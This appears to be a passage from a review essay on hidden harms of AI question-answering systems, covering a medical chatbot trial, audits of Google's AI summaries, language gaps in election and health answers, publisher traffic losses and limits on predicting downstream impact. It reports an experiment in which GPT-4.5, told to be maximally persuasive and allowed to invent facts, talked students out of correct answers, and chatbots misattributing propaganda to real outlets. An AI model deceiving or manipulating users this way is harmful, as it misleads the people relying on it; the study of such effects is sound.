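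The researchers took 236 exam questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

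GPT-4o simulated the patients by reading a scenario and playing someone with no medical knowledge who consults a chatbot. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. Their choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

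The researchers then checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. A perfect match would give a slope of 1, meaning that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people would too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of action, depending on the model, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

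Both tests clearly overestimated how well people would do. There is weaker evidence that the tests don't help predict which scenarios will go badly. Each slope was estimated from only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide (for Command R+ and conditions, −0.01 plus or minus 0.51), so these results don't rule out a moderately useful relationship. The exam scores for individual conditions are also noisy, because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on the type of bleed that caused the headache. Still, a developer who had relied on either test would have expected a helpful product, so this is a failure of validity in the sense used above.

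### Newer models and real symptoms

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and newer models have long since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether their users would also do better. The comparison group is also dated, because AI summaries were not yet common in search results. Someone who uses a search engine for the same task today may well read an AI-written answer first.

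The scenarios were also acted, by people paid £2.25 to take part. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Someone with a real pain can say where it is without rereading a page of text, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right. But they may also be frightened, and no doctor has written down the relevant facts for them. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies based on written scenarios are not enough, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they use. Illness also involves more than one decision. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and found that the patients used chatbots throughout their treatment, including to make sense of medical jargon, to communicate with their doctors and for company.

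Google has tested a newer system on people with real symptoms. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered a symptom-checking chatbot to users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash with few instructions, let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before suggesting diagnoses, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose. Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted the list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

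The four versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead, and each of the four was more accurate than that one. This suggests that chatbots could recover a fair amount of the information missing from the Oxford transcripts by asking for it. SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read transcripts of the same SymptomAI conversations, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone.

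In terms of the formula, Breda and colleagues found a way to raise a. They did not measure r, because they scored the chatbot's list rather than what participants concluded from it. A list of five also gives users more to choose from than Oxford's participants had, and they handled an average of 2.21 suggestions badly. The study had no group without AI. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and those reports may contain errors.

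Google's other trial has the same gap. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in the Google Health app that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. It asks about the visit, explains what to expect, suggests questions to raise and writes a summary. The control group used a chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with minimal instructions. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 5,960 American adults agreed to take part, 1,656 started, and 802 remained in the analysis after exclusions.

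In a survey right after the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the preparation chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. More of them were also confident about what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%). Three doctors who did not know which chatbot was in each session rated 67.2% of the preparation chatbot's sessions as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the control chatbot's. Ratings for medical safety were high for both (93.7% and 96.4%), with no significant difference.

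These outcomes are quite different from Oxford's. Feeling prepared has some value, especially before a fifteen-minute appointment, but a person can feel prepared and be wrong about their condition. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations, and they conclude that satisfaction cannot be used to measure clinical quality. The Oxford participants who were happy to recommend GPT-4o fit that conclusion. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported having seen a clinician, too few to show whether the preparation had helped.

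The exclusions also weaken the comparison. Tan and colleagues dropped conversations that were empty, off topic or started from the wrong part of the app, which left 46% of conversations with the preparation chatbot but only 37% of those with the control. Because staying in the trial depended on how people used their chatbot, the two groups were no longer purely random. For example, 35.2% of the preparation group's conversations concerned a visit to a specialist, compared with 22.7% of the control group's. The advantage in feeling prepared remained after a statistical adjustment for this and other differences. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial, and Tan and colleagues all work at Google. They have published the instructions given to each chatbot, so outsiders can at least repeat the comparison.

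The clearest benefit comes from users with training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on written cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of the others made the correct diagnosis. Medical students know which findings to pass on and can judge whether a suggestion fits, the two steps where the Oxford participants had the most trouble. The result shows that people and chatbots can work well together, but it provides little evidence about the general public.

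Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a closer test of the Oxford result. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China completed the study in July 2025, with 6,360 members of the public and 48 short scenarios. Participants answered once without help, then again after using either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. This design can show how many people a tool corrects and how many it misleads, which the Oxford design could not. The registration gives no results.

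Trials with people who use the answers are a small part of the research on health chatbots. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 96 articles on chatbots as a source of health information for patients and the public. Most rated the chatbots' output or surveyed people about their use and opinions, and few observed what people did.

### When people accept wrong answers

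The Oxford participants often passed over correct suggestions. Other experiments have measured how readily people accept incorrect ones, and what makes them do so.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. In the experiment most relevant to fluent wording, 420 students then received advice from an AI system on five of the questions. On the first four, the advice was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the system always argued for the wrong answer.

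Some students discussed the question with a chatbot for up to five minutes, while others saw a single line claiming to give the correct answer. After the conversation, 42% of students gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% after the single line. The conversation included arguments and replies to objections as well as fluent prose, so the gap cannot be attributed to wording alone. It is still a large effect, given that these students had been almost certain of their correct answers.

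Half of the students also learned the correct answer after each question. Among those who talked to the chatbot and had seen it fail four times, 21% still followed it on the fifth question, compared with 67% of those who had seen it succeed four times. Among students who did not learn the correct answers, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adjusted their trust only when they promptly learned the correct answers. Outside the laboratory, a person who takes bad advice about a diet or a contract may not find out for months, or ever.

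Ordinary use may be less bad than this. Jones and colleagues instructed the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer has no such instruction. The students also showed some resistance to wrong advice. In two earlier experiments, a chatbot that disagreed with them on the first question they discussed won 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. However, the instructions had warned students that the adviser might be mistaken, which should have made them more careful than usual. In a further experiment, where the advice was a mix of right and wrong, students followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and another participant's 65% of the time.

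The evidence on citations is less consistent. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a randomised experiment on a representative sample of Americans, in which even incorrect or invented links and references increased trust in AI search results. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which citations were associated with less over-reliance, while explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

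Both findings can be true, because the American experiment measured how much people trusted the results and the one in the review measured whether they accepted wrong answers. A link can make an answer look respectable and also give a sceptical reader a way to check it, so its effect probably depends on how many people open it, and many don't. Columbia Journalism Review reports that participants in one study of AI and news, one of whom called trust "a transitive property", looked for names such as CNN among the citations and took them as proof, often without clicking.

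*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides better evidence on clicking, from a randomised field experiment with Google's search summaries. According to PPC Land, the experiment involved 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, and clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% when a summary appeared. Because of the randomisation, the drop cannot simply reflect the kinds of question that produce a summary, as the difference in the Pew figures could. Not clicking is sensible when the summary is right, but it also means that fewer people see the page that would correct a mistaken summary.

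Similar average accuracy can hide a difference in risk. *The Decision to Verify* summarises controlled experiments in which people did about equally well overall with a language model and with web search. In one comparison, on product research, people using the language model tended to accept the first answer they received, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. In another, on medical questions, people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

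Warnings have had limited success. The review of AI advisers describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the advice. A warning that makes people equally suspicious of every answer raises c and lowers r.

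In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, a survey of 2,460 people, 285 said they had put off or cancelled medical care because of advice from AI. They made up 11.6% of the sample and nearly a fifth of those who had ever used AI for health advice. The respondents were fairly young and a third were students, so the share in the general population could be quite different. Some of the 285 were probably right to delay or cancel care, but we can't tell from their answers how many were wrong to.

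## Harms that scores, users and makers do not register

Someone who puts off seeing a doctor on a chatbot's advice may never find out whether the advice was wrong, and the company that runs the chatbot probably won't either. Hidden harm is harm that does not show up in a system's test scores, or that its users or makers do not notice when it happens. A harm missed by one of these may be detected by another, so it helps to ask which of them are missing a particular harm, and why.

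Readers may overlook an error because it has a link next to it. An average score may hide the fact that one group of people gets much worse answers than everyone else. A wrong answer may harm someone who never saw it. Some harms build up over millions of searches, none of which does noticeable damage by itself.

### Answers that look sourced

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put thousands of health questions to Google and examined the AI summaries. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the pages it cited. The advice could still be sound, but the links made it look as though a published source had recommended it, and the parent would have had to read the cited pages to discover otherwise.

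In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) measured how often Google's summaries go beyond their sources across 19 subject areas. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their program collected searches trending in the United States and entered them into Google, using a new browser profile each time so that past searches could not affect the results. Google produced a summary for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches (13.7%), and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

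A language model then split the summaries into factual claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its summary cited. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims, with examples from the audit.

| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages clearly support it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Cited pages support it loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
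| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

Overall, 11.0% of claims lacked proper support. Every claim had support in 41.9% of summaries, while fewer than half did in 2.7%. Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model had rated Google's summaries too favorably.

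An unsupported claim can still be true. AXS may well have been selling Coachella tickets even though none of the cited pages contained that information. Some of the 11.0% also comes from the audit's method, because Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, which accounted for about 14% of citations. If those sites supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

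Google takes the temperatures in weather forecasts from live data, and they had changed by the time the program read the cited pages, often hours or days later. This is the main reason that only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support. A supported claim can also be false, because a summary can repeat a mistake on the page it cites.

Google responded that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages, and that they can go beyond the user's question because Google runs related searches in the background, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The audit had allowed for summaries that draw on several pages by comparing each claim with every cited page. The background searches could explain why a summary contains true statements with no visible source, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to check them.

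Improving the model does not necessarily make its answers easier to check. In Oumi's test, Google's summaries became more accurate after the move from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The summaries cited Facebook for 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, so a reader who saw Facebook cited would have learned little about whether the answer was correct.

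Agnoli and colleagues took their health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors list what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. After correcting for errors made by the checking program, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Accuracy was unrelated to citation support. Where doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, an AI model graded 22.2% of summaries as making such a claim.

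Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of health claims, but the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches, and accepted support from any page the summary cited. The HealthBench questions were typically about 30 words long, and Agnoli and colleagues seem to have required support from the pages attached to each statement. Neither set of questions is typical of health searches, so the figure for ordinary searches could be well above 56.7%.

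Agnoli and colleagues also found that summaries had no citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. Leaving out citations is a fault, but it also means readers have no links to mistake for proof.

Older systems had similar trouble with news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an October 2025 report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. According to the EBU's summary, a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems and a fifth had major inaccuracies. These results are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models.

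### Groups that an average conceals

When Arizona officials cannot match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter can confirm it. In 2026 the deadline for doing so was 8 November, five calendar days after the election. Five of six chatbots tested that June gave an older deadline of five business days, which would have been 10 November. A voter who relied on that answer and tried to confirm their signature on Monday 9 November would have been too late.

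This error comes from a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. With advice from current and former election officials, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, wrote 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask for each of ten American states. They put each question to the six chatbots' models in English and Spanish, producing 1,800 answers. A language model first flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then compared the answers with reference answers based on official sources.

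In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Incomplete answers accounted for about two thirds of the gap. They were correct as far as they went but could still lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polling place. Of the English answers, 12% were out of date or wrong, compared with 18% of the Spanish ones.

An overall score could easily hide this gap. If one voter in ten asked in Spanish, overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 55% = 69.4%, less than two points below accuracy in English. If accuracy in Spanish then fell ten points, the overall score would fall by only one.

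The gap was larger for some questions and models. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 42% in Spanish. Across all questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was close behind GPT-5.5 in English, at 84%, but lost more than 20 points in Spanish. A voter-information group choosing between those two models on their English scores would have had little reason to expect such a difference in Spanish.

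The choice of questions could also have hidden the gap. For each state, De la Fuente and colleagues wrote five more questions that assumed something false or misleading, such as widespread voting by noncitizens. The models rejected the assumption in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, so someone who had tested only these questions would have concluded that Spanish speakers get answers of almost the same quality.

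The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, so small differences between models mean little. The language gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since every model did worse in Spanish. The researchers chose states for their complicated or recently changed rules, and they tested five of the six models through the developers' programming interface, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have.

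Headline error rates for election answers vary so much partly because testers count different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% "failed" when bias and choice of sources also counted. The States United Democracy Center checked whether answers sent voters to their state's official election website, and fewer than half did. All of these numbers could be correct, but someone who sees only "90% failed" cannot tell how many voters would have missed a deadline.

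A single accuracy figure can also hide how few answers are usable. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,035 people across Nepal between October 2023 and February 2024 to ask GPT-3.5 questions. The model answered either on its own or with passages from health booklets and training manuals. Four specialists labelled the replies to 14,132 questions, most of them in Nepali.

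The specialists rated 62.1% of the replies accurate. But 43.8% of the accurate replies had some other fault, such as leaving out something important, and only 35.1% of all replies met every criterion. These figures are consistent, since the 56.2% of accurate replies with no other fault make up about 35% of all replies. The paper's discussion gives different figures (58.8% accurate, and further faults in 84.4% of accurate replies), which are inconsistent.

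The paper also states that 74.0% of all replies were inadequate, which is impossible if 35.1% were adequate in every respect. The percentages for the five usability problems add up to 100, so 74.0% is almost certainly the share of recorded problems that involved inadequate replies.

The specialists labelled 98 replies, about 0.7%, as unsafe because they failed to deal properly with violence, abuse or mental health problems that could threaten someone's life. This low rate may not hold in private use, because participants used the chatbot in group workshops, where others could sometimes see their screens. Sexual violence was the topic they raised least. Someone in danger at home had good reason not to ask about it there, and might well ask in private.

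GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and some of the faults came from the study's own settings, since a length limit cut off 65% of replies mid-sentence. When the researchers ran 100 of the questions through GPT-4, accurate replies rose from 26 to 50, although these questions seem to have been harder than most. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate replies, 17 were in Nepali written in the Latin alphabet, which is how most participants typed. It did better when it answered the same kind of question in Devanagari, the usual script for Nepali. A tester who used only properly written Devanagari questions could have missed this problem.

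### Harm to people who never asked

A landlord who turned away a tenant because of a wrong answer from New York City's chatbot would have had no reason to complain, because the answer suited the landlord. The city would have seen the conversation as another question answered successfully.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined how often harm falls on people outside the conversation. They collected all 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong.

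Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Li and colleagues argue that this removes an important check, because the people who choose to use the technology and benefit from it mostly do not bear the risk. Users can stop using a tool that regularly hurts them, but third parties usually have no such choice.

These figures do not apply directly to question answering. Malicious use was the most common cause, in 198 incidents, and much of it involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. Fewer than half of the incidents involved systems that produced only text. False statements presented as fact contributed to 56 incidents and were the most common cause of harm to users. So the study is good evidence that reported harm from generative AI usually falls on outsiders, but it doesn't show that harm from wrong answers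 does.

The incidents include wrong answers that harmed people other than the user. In several, someone gave a court false information that an AI system had produced. The user had failed to check it, but the judge and the opposing side also had to deal with it. Such cases come to light because the opposing side has a motive to check every claim and there is usually a public record, whereas a landlord's decision about a tenant involves no such opponent or record.

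Li and colleagues warn that their 499 incidents are probably not representative. Sensational cases that the public easily understands, such as deepfake impersonations, may be over-reported. People who use AI at work or university without permission have a reason to hide it, and companies need not publish the problems they find in their own testing. Reporting bias could therefore inflate the share of incidents that harm outsiders, because deepfakes attract attention, and still miss most outsiders harmed by ordinary wrong answers.

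Li and colleagues also had to guess at some outcomes. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the right decision, so the researchers assumed the worst and recorded severe harm to the user. They describe an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, in which the great majority harmed the person using the system. They attribute the difference between that result and their own to generative AI. That may be right, but they classified incidents by hand while the earlier analysis used language models, so the method could explain some of the difference.

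### Losses that build up slowly

The travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90% when Google introduced AI summaries. Stereogum, a music website, blames the summaries for a 70% drop in its advertising income. Xu and colleagues cite both cases from news reports. No single search seriously damaged either site, and the people who searched may have got what they wanted.

Incident databases are poorly suited to recording gradual harm. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one of them, the AIAAIC repository, also requires it to be sudden. A database could perhaps record the closure of The Planet D, but a website that loses a tenth of its visitors over a year and then lets one writer go has no obvious event to report. Li and colleagues expect other gradual harms to be missing for the same reason, including any decline in critical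 thinking among people who rely heavily on AI.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment is still the best measurement of the effect on websites. Xu and colleagues give the drop in clicks as 38%, not 39.8%, and add that the summaries led to 33% more searches ending without a click. People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches, which makes it harder to argue that users benefited at the websites' expense.

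A website's total loss also depends on how many of its visitors come from searches that show a summary. As a rough estimate,

share of search visits lost = share of searches with a summary × reduction in clicks

This assumes that, if there were no summaries, the searches that now produce one would bring the site as many visits per search as those that don't. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 13.7% of trending searches produced a summary, which gives a loss of 0.137 × 38%, or about 5%. For searches that began with "how", 84.3% produced a summary, and the loss is about 32%. A site full of instructions for fixing bicycles would therefore lose a far larger share of its visits than one that people find by typing its name.

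Other evidence is roughly consistent with losses of this size. Xu and colleagues cite a non-randomised study, which estimates that the summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The trade association Digital Content Next surveyed established publishers and found that their visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. That decline may have other causes, such as readers switching to chatbots.

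The losses at The Planet D and Stereogum were much larger than these figures. A site whose visitors all came from searches with a summary would lose 38% of them if clicks fell by the average amount. Either the summaries harmed these two sites more than most, or something else contributed, such as a change in how Google ranks pages.

Lost visits matter most to sites that depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues report that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in Google's summaries carried display adverts. They argue that Google keeps its own advertising income while publishers lose theirs. Their evidence is thin, because only 164 of the 7,583 results pages with a summary carried a sponsored advert. However, they sampled trending topics rather than shopping searches, which carry such adverts more often.

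Google's summaries differ from an ordinary competitor that wins customers by being more convenient, because they depend on the pages whose visitors they divert. Printed encyclopedias lost customers to Wikipedia through ordinary competition, and few people now regard this as a harm that someone should have prevented. During the audit, publishers could keep their pages out of Google's summaries only with settings that also affected how the pages appeared in ordinary search results.

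Xu and colleagues suggest that the process could also eventually make the summaries less reliable. If publishers earn less, they may produce less original work, and Google would have to rely more on social media posts. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a 40-day audit could not have detected it.

### Harmful compared with what?

An error rate alone cannot show whether a system does more harm than good, because that also depends on what people would use instead. In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot were better at naming the likely condition, but in other areas the usual alternative may be worse than AI. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, ran one of the few tests that compare AI with the usual alternative.

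The testers started from 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. The testers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and recorded any AI summaries that three of the search engines displayed.

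The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time and left it completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above the search results corrected it in most cases, but less often than the chatbots did, and they left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary search results did.

The comparison depends on what counts as a failure. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, so one good link at the bottom was enough to pass, even though many users would never have reached it. Chatbots also got some leniency. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention any doubts until the sixth paragraph. NPR counted such answers as neither successful corrections nor complete failures.

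The mix of search engines may also have favoured the chatbots. One of the four was Yandex, a Russian search engine that might do badly on questions about Russian propaganda. NPR left Yandex out of the results for AI summaries because it rarely produced any.

The overall result for AI summaries is an average that hides large differences. Google's summaries corrected the false story most of the time, while those from Microsoft's Bing usually did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that questions like these are rare and not representative of normal use. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the chatbots did better on the same questions. Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it, so repeating them would not show whether Bing handles similar questions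 better.

The same technology can look better or worse depending on the baseline. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (September 2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims had doubled in a year. Developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, which made them more useful for some questions but also gave them more chances to repeat falsehoods. The test compared chatbots with their predecessors, so it could not show whether people would have been better off with a search engine.

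Whether Google's summaries use better sources than ordinary search also depends on which search results they are compared with. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues gave the summaries' sources an average of 0.73 and all first-page results an average of 0.61. The first page scored lower because half of its links led to social media, video and similar sites. Its top three results, however, scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources. Since people tend to read from the top, the summaries' sources may be little or no better than those people would otherwise have seen.

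For health questions, where Google has particularly strict rules for ranking pages, Agnoli and colleagues compared the sources of Google's summaries with the top five search results. The summaries' sources did worse on four of six standard criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author. The summaries also relied more on commercial sites such as WebMD and less on universities and government bodies. But the researchers did not grade the answers in the top five results, so they could not show whether the summaries or the search results gave better advice.

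The tests in Spanish and Nepali had no such comparison. A Spanish-speaking voter might find a complete answer on the state's website, or only an English page. In Nepal, Sharma and colleagues write, stigma and a lack of information keep many people from getting help with sexual and reproductive health. Someone who would otherwise have asked nobody might be better off with a chatbot that is accurate 62% of the time, or might go from being unsure to being confidently wrong. The study's participants included almost 2,000 community health volunteers, who put questions to the chatbot. The researchers would have had a baseline if they had also asked the volunteers to answer some.

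## The argument that authors cannot predict downstream impact

Researchers who release a model or dataset often have little control over it afterwards, and many doubt that they could have predicted its effects. The case for that doubt has five premises:

1. A general-purpose model has no fixed use when its authors release it.
2. Other people adapt it and combine it with other software, often without telling the authors.
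3. Whether an answer causes harm depends on how people behave.
4. Rare failures do not show up in tests of a feasible size.
5. Deployment changes the world in which the authors tested the model, because publishers, users and manipulators adapt to it.

Therefore, authors cannot predict the downstream impact of their work.

All five premises are at least partly true. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what an author would have to predict, which could be the kind of harm, its rate, who bears it, or when it happens. Before New York City launched its business chatbot, someone who knew how language models work could have predicted that it would sometimes misstate employment and housing law, and that workers and tenants would bear some of the harm. Estimating the rate would have required testing the chatbot on typical questions. Nobody could have predicted when a particular landlord would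 act on a wrong answer.

### A model with no fixed use

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model, such as Google's BERT, that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. They called such models "unfinished intermediate objects", which a different organisation may adapt for purposes nobody foresaw. They wrote that it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system with specific users.

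They still proposed that authors test a model on a representative set of possible tasks and publish the results, as manufacturers do with data sheets for metals and plastics. A steelmaker doesn't know whether a beam will end up in a bridge or a barn, but engineers can work with its published strength. The comparison slightly overstates how well benchmark results carry over to new uses, because steel is about as strong in a barn as in a bridge, whereas the systems trained on SQuAD did much worse on Amazon reviews than on Wikipedia articles. Tests on stand-in tasks are therefore better for revealing kinds of failure than for predicting how often they will occur.

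Wide reuse also makes some predictions easier. Bommasani and colleagues warn that adapted models inherit the flaws of the original, so one defect can spread to many products. An author who finds a defect before release therefore has good reason to expect it in those products, unless the people who adapt the model remove it or filter the output.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, describe a use that would have been hard to guess. Developers built sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, to assess product reviews. Other people later used them to predict suicidal intent. The developers might never have thought of that use, but they could have expected that someone would run the classifiers on texts other than reviews, and that the classifiers would perform worse on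 those texts.

For chatbots, the premise is weaker than it was in 2021, because companies can now see what people use them for. OpenAI counts the ChatGPT messages about healthcare, so it doesn't have to guess whether people will ask its next model for medical advice. University researchers don't have these records, but they can read the published figures.

### Changes the authors never hear about

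Bommasani and colleagues divide the path from data to users into five stages: creating data, selecting it, training a model, adapting the model and deploying it. A different organisation may run each stage, and many researchers work only on training. The people who built the language model in the Airbus project could not have known that the pilots' manual identified engines in its headings. But they presumably knew how little text the model could take in at once, so they could have foreseen that people would split long documents and lose some context.

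How much authors learn about later uses also depends on how they release their work. Anyone could download BERT and use it privately. In 2021, people could use GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, only through the company's interface, so OpenAI could much more easily learn what they did with it.

Authors' ignorance of unintended uses would be a serious obstacle if those uses caused most of the harm. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) provides a rough check, based on reports in an AI incident database. Unreliable models contributed to more than half of the cases. Irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance contributed to 30.9%. Since 15.1% of all cases involved both an unreliable model and a problem with its use, about 16% involved a problem with use but not with reliability.

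Even some of that 16% was probably foreseeable, since it includes people relying too much on a system's output. The database covers many kinds of AI software and includes only reported incidents, so the share for question-answering systems could differ. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that most harm comes from uses nobody could have expected.

Authors do fail to foresee the setting where a system will be used, and therefore many of the people it might harm. The Google researchers who built TaPas to answer questions about tables had little reason to think of airline passengers.

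### Harm that depends on how people behave

The Oxford trial is probably the best evidence for the third premise. People using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone, and tests with exam questions or simulated patients had not predicted how badly people would do.

But the trial also shows how to measure what those tests missed. The researchers could measure how often users reached the right conclusion, even though nobody could have known whether a particular participant would mention that the headache came on suddenly. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones.

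The main obstacles are money and time. A trial requires a working system and hundreds of participants, and someone who publishes a dataset may have no system to test. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews decades of environmental and safety regulation, also finds that risks have been harder to manage when they depend strongly on how people and institutions respond to an innovation. Testing the model alone therefore can't reveal the rate of harm, which a trial can estimate, at least for the people and tasks it includes.

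Authors can often say who a system might harm without knowing how anyone will behave. Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that a system affects the people it describes or ranks as well as the people who use it. Their examples include an academic whom students rate on Rate My Professors and a musician on Spotify. Similarly, a chatbot that answers questions about housing law could harm tenants even if only landlords used it.

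### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A system that answers 3,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake could still have a failure rate high enough to matter. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made this point to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without deaths or complications. They recommended a simple formula, often called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n cases, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

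To derive the rule, let p be the system's failure rate, and assume that the test questions are independent draws from the questions people will ask. The chance of n questions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

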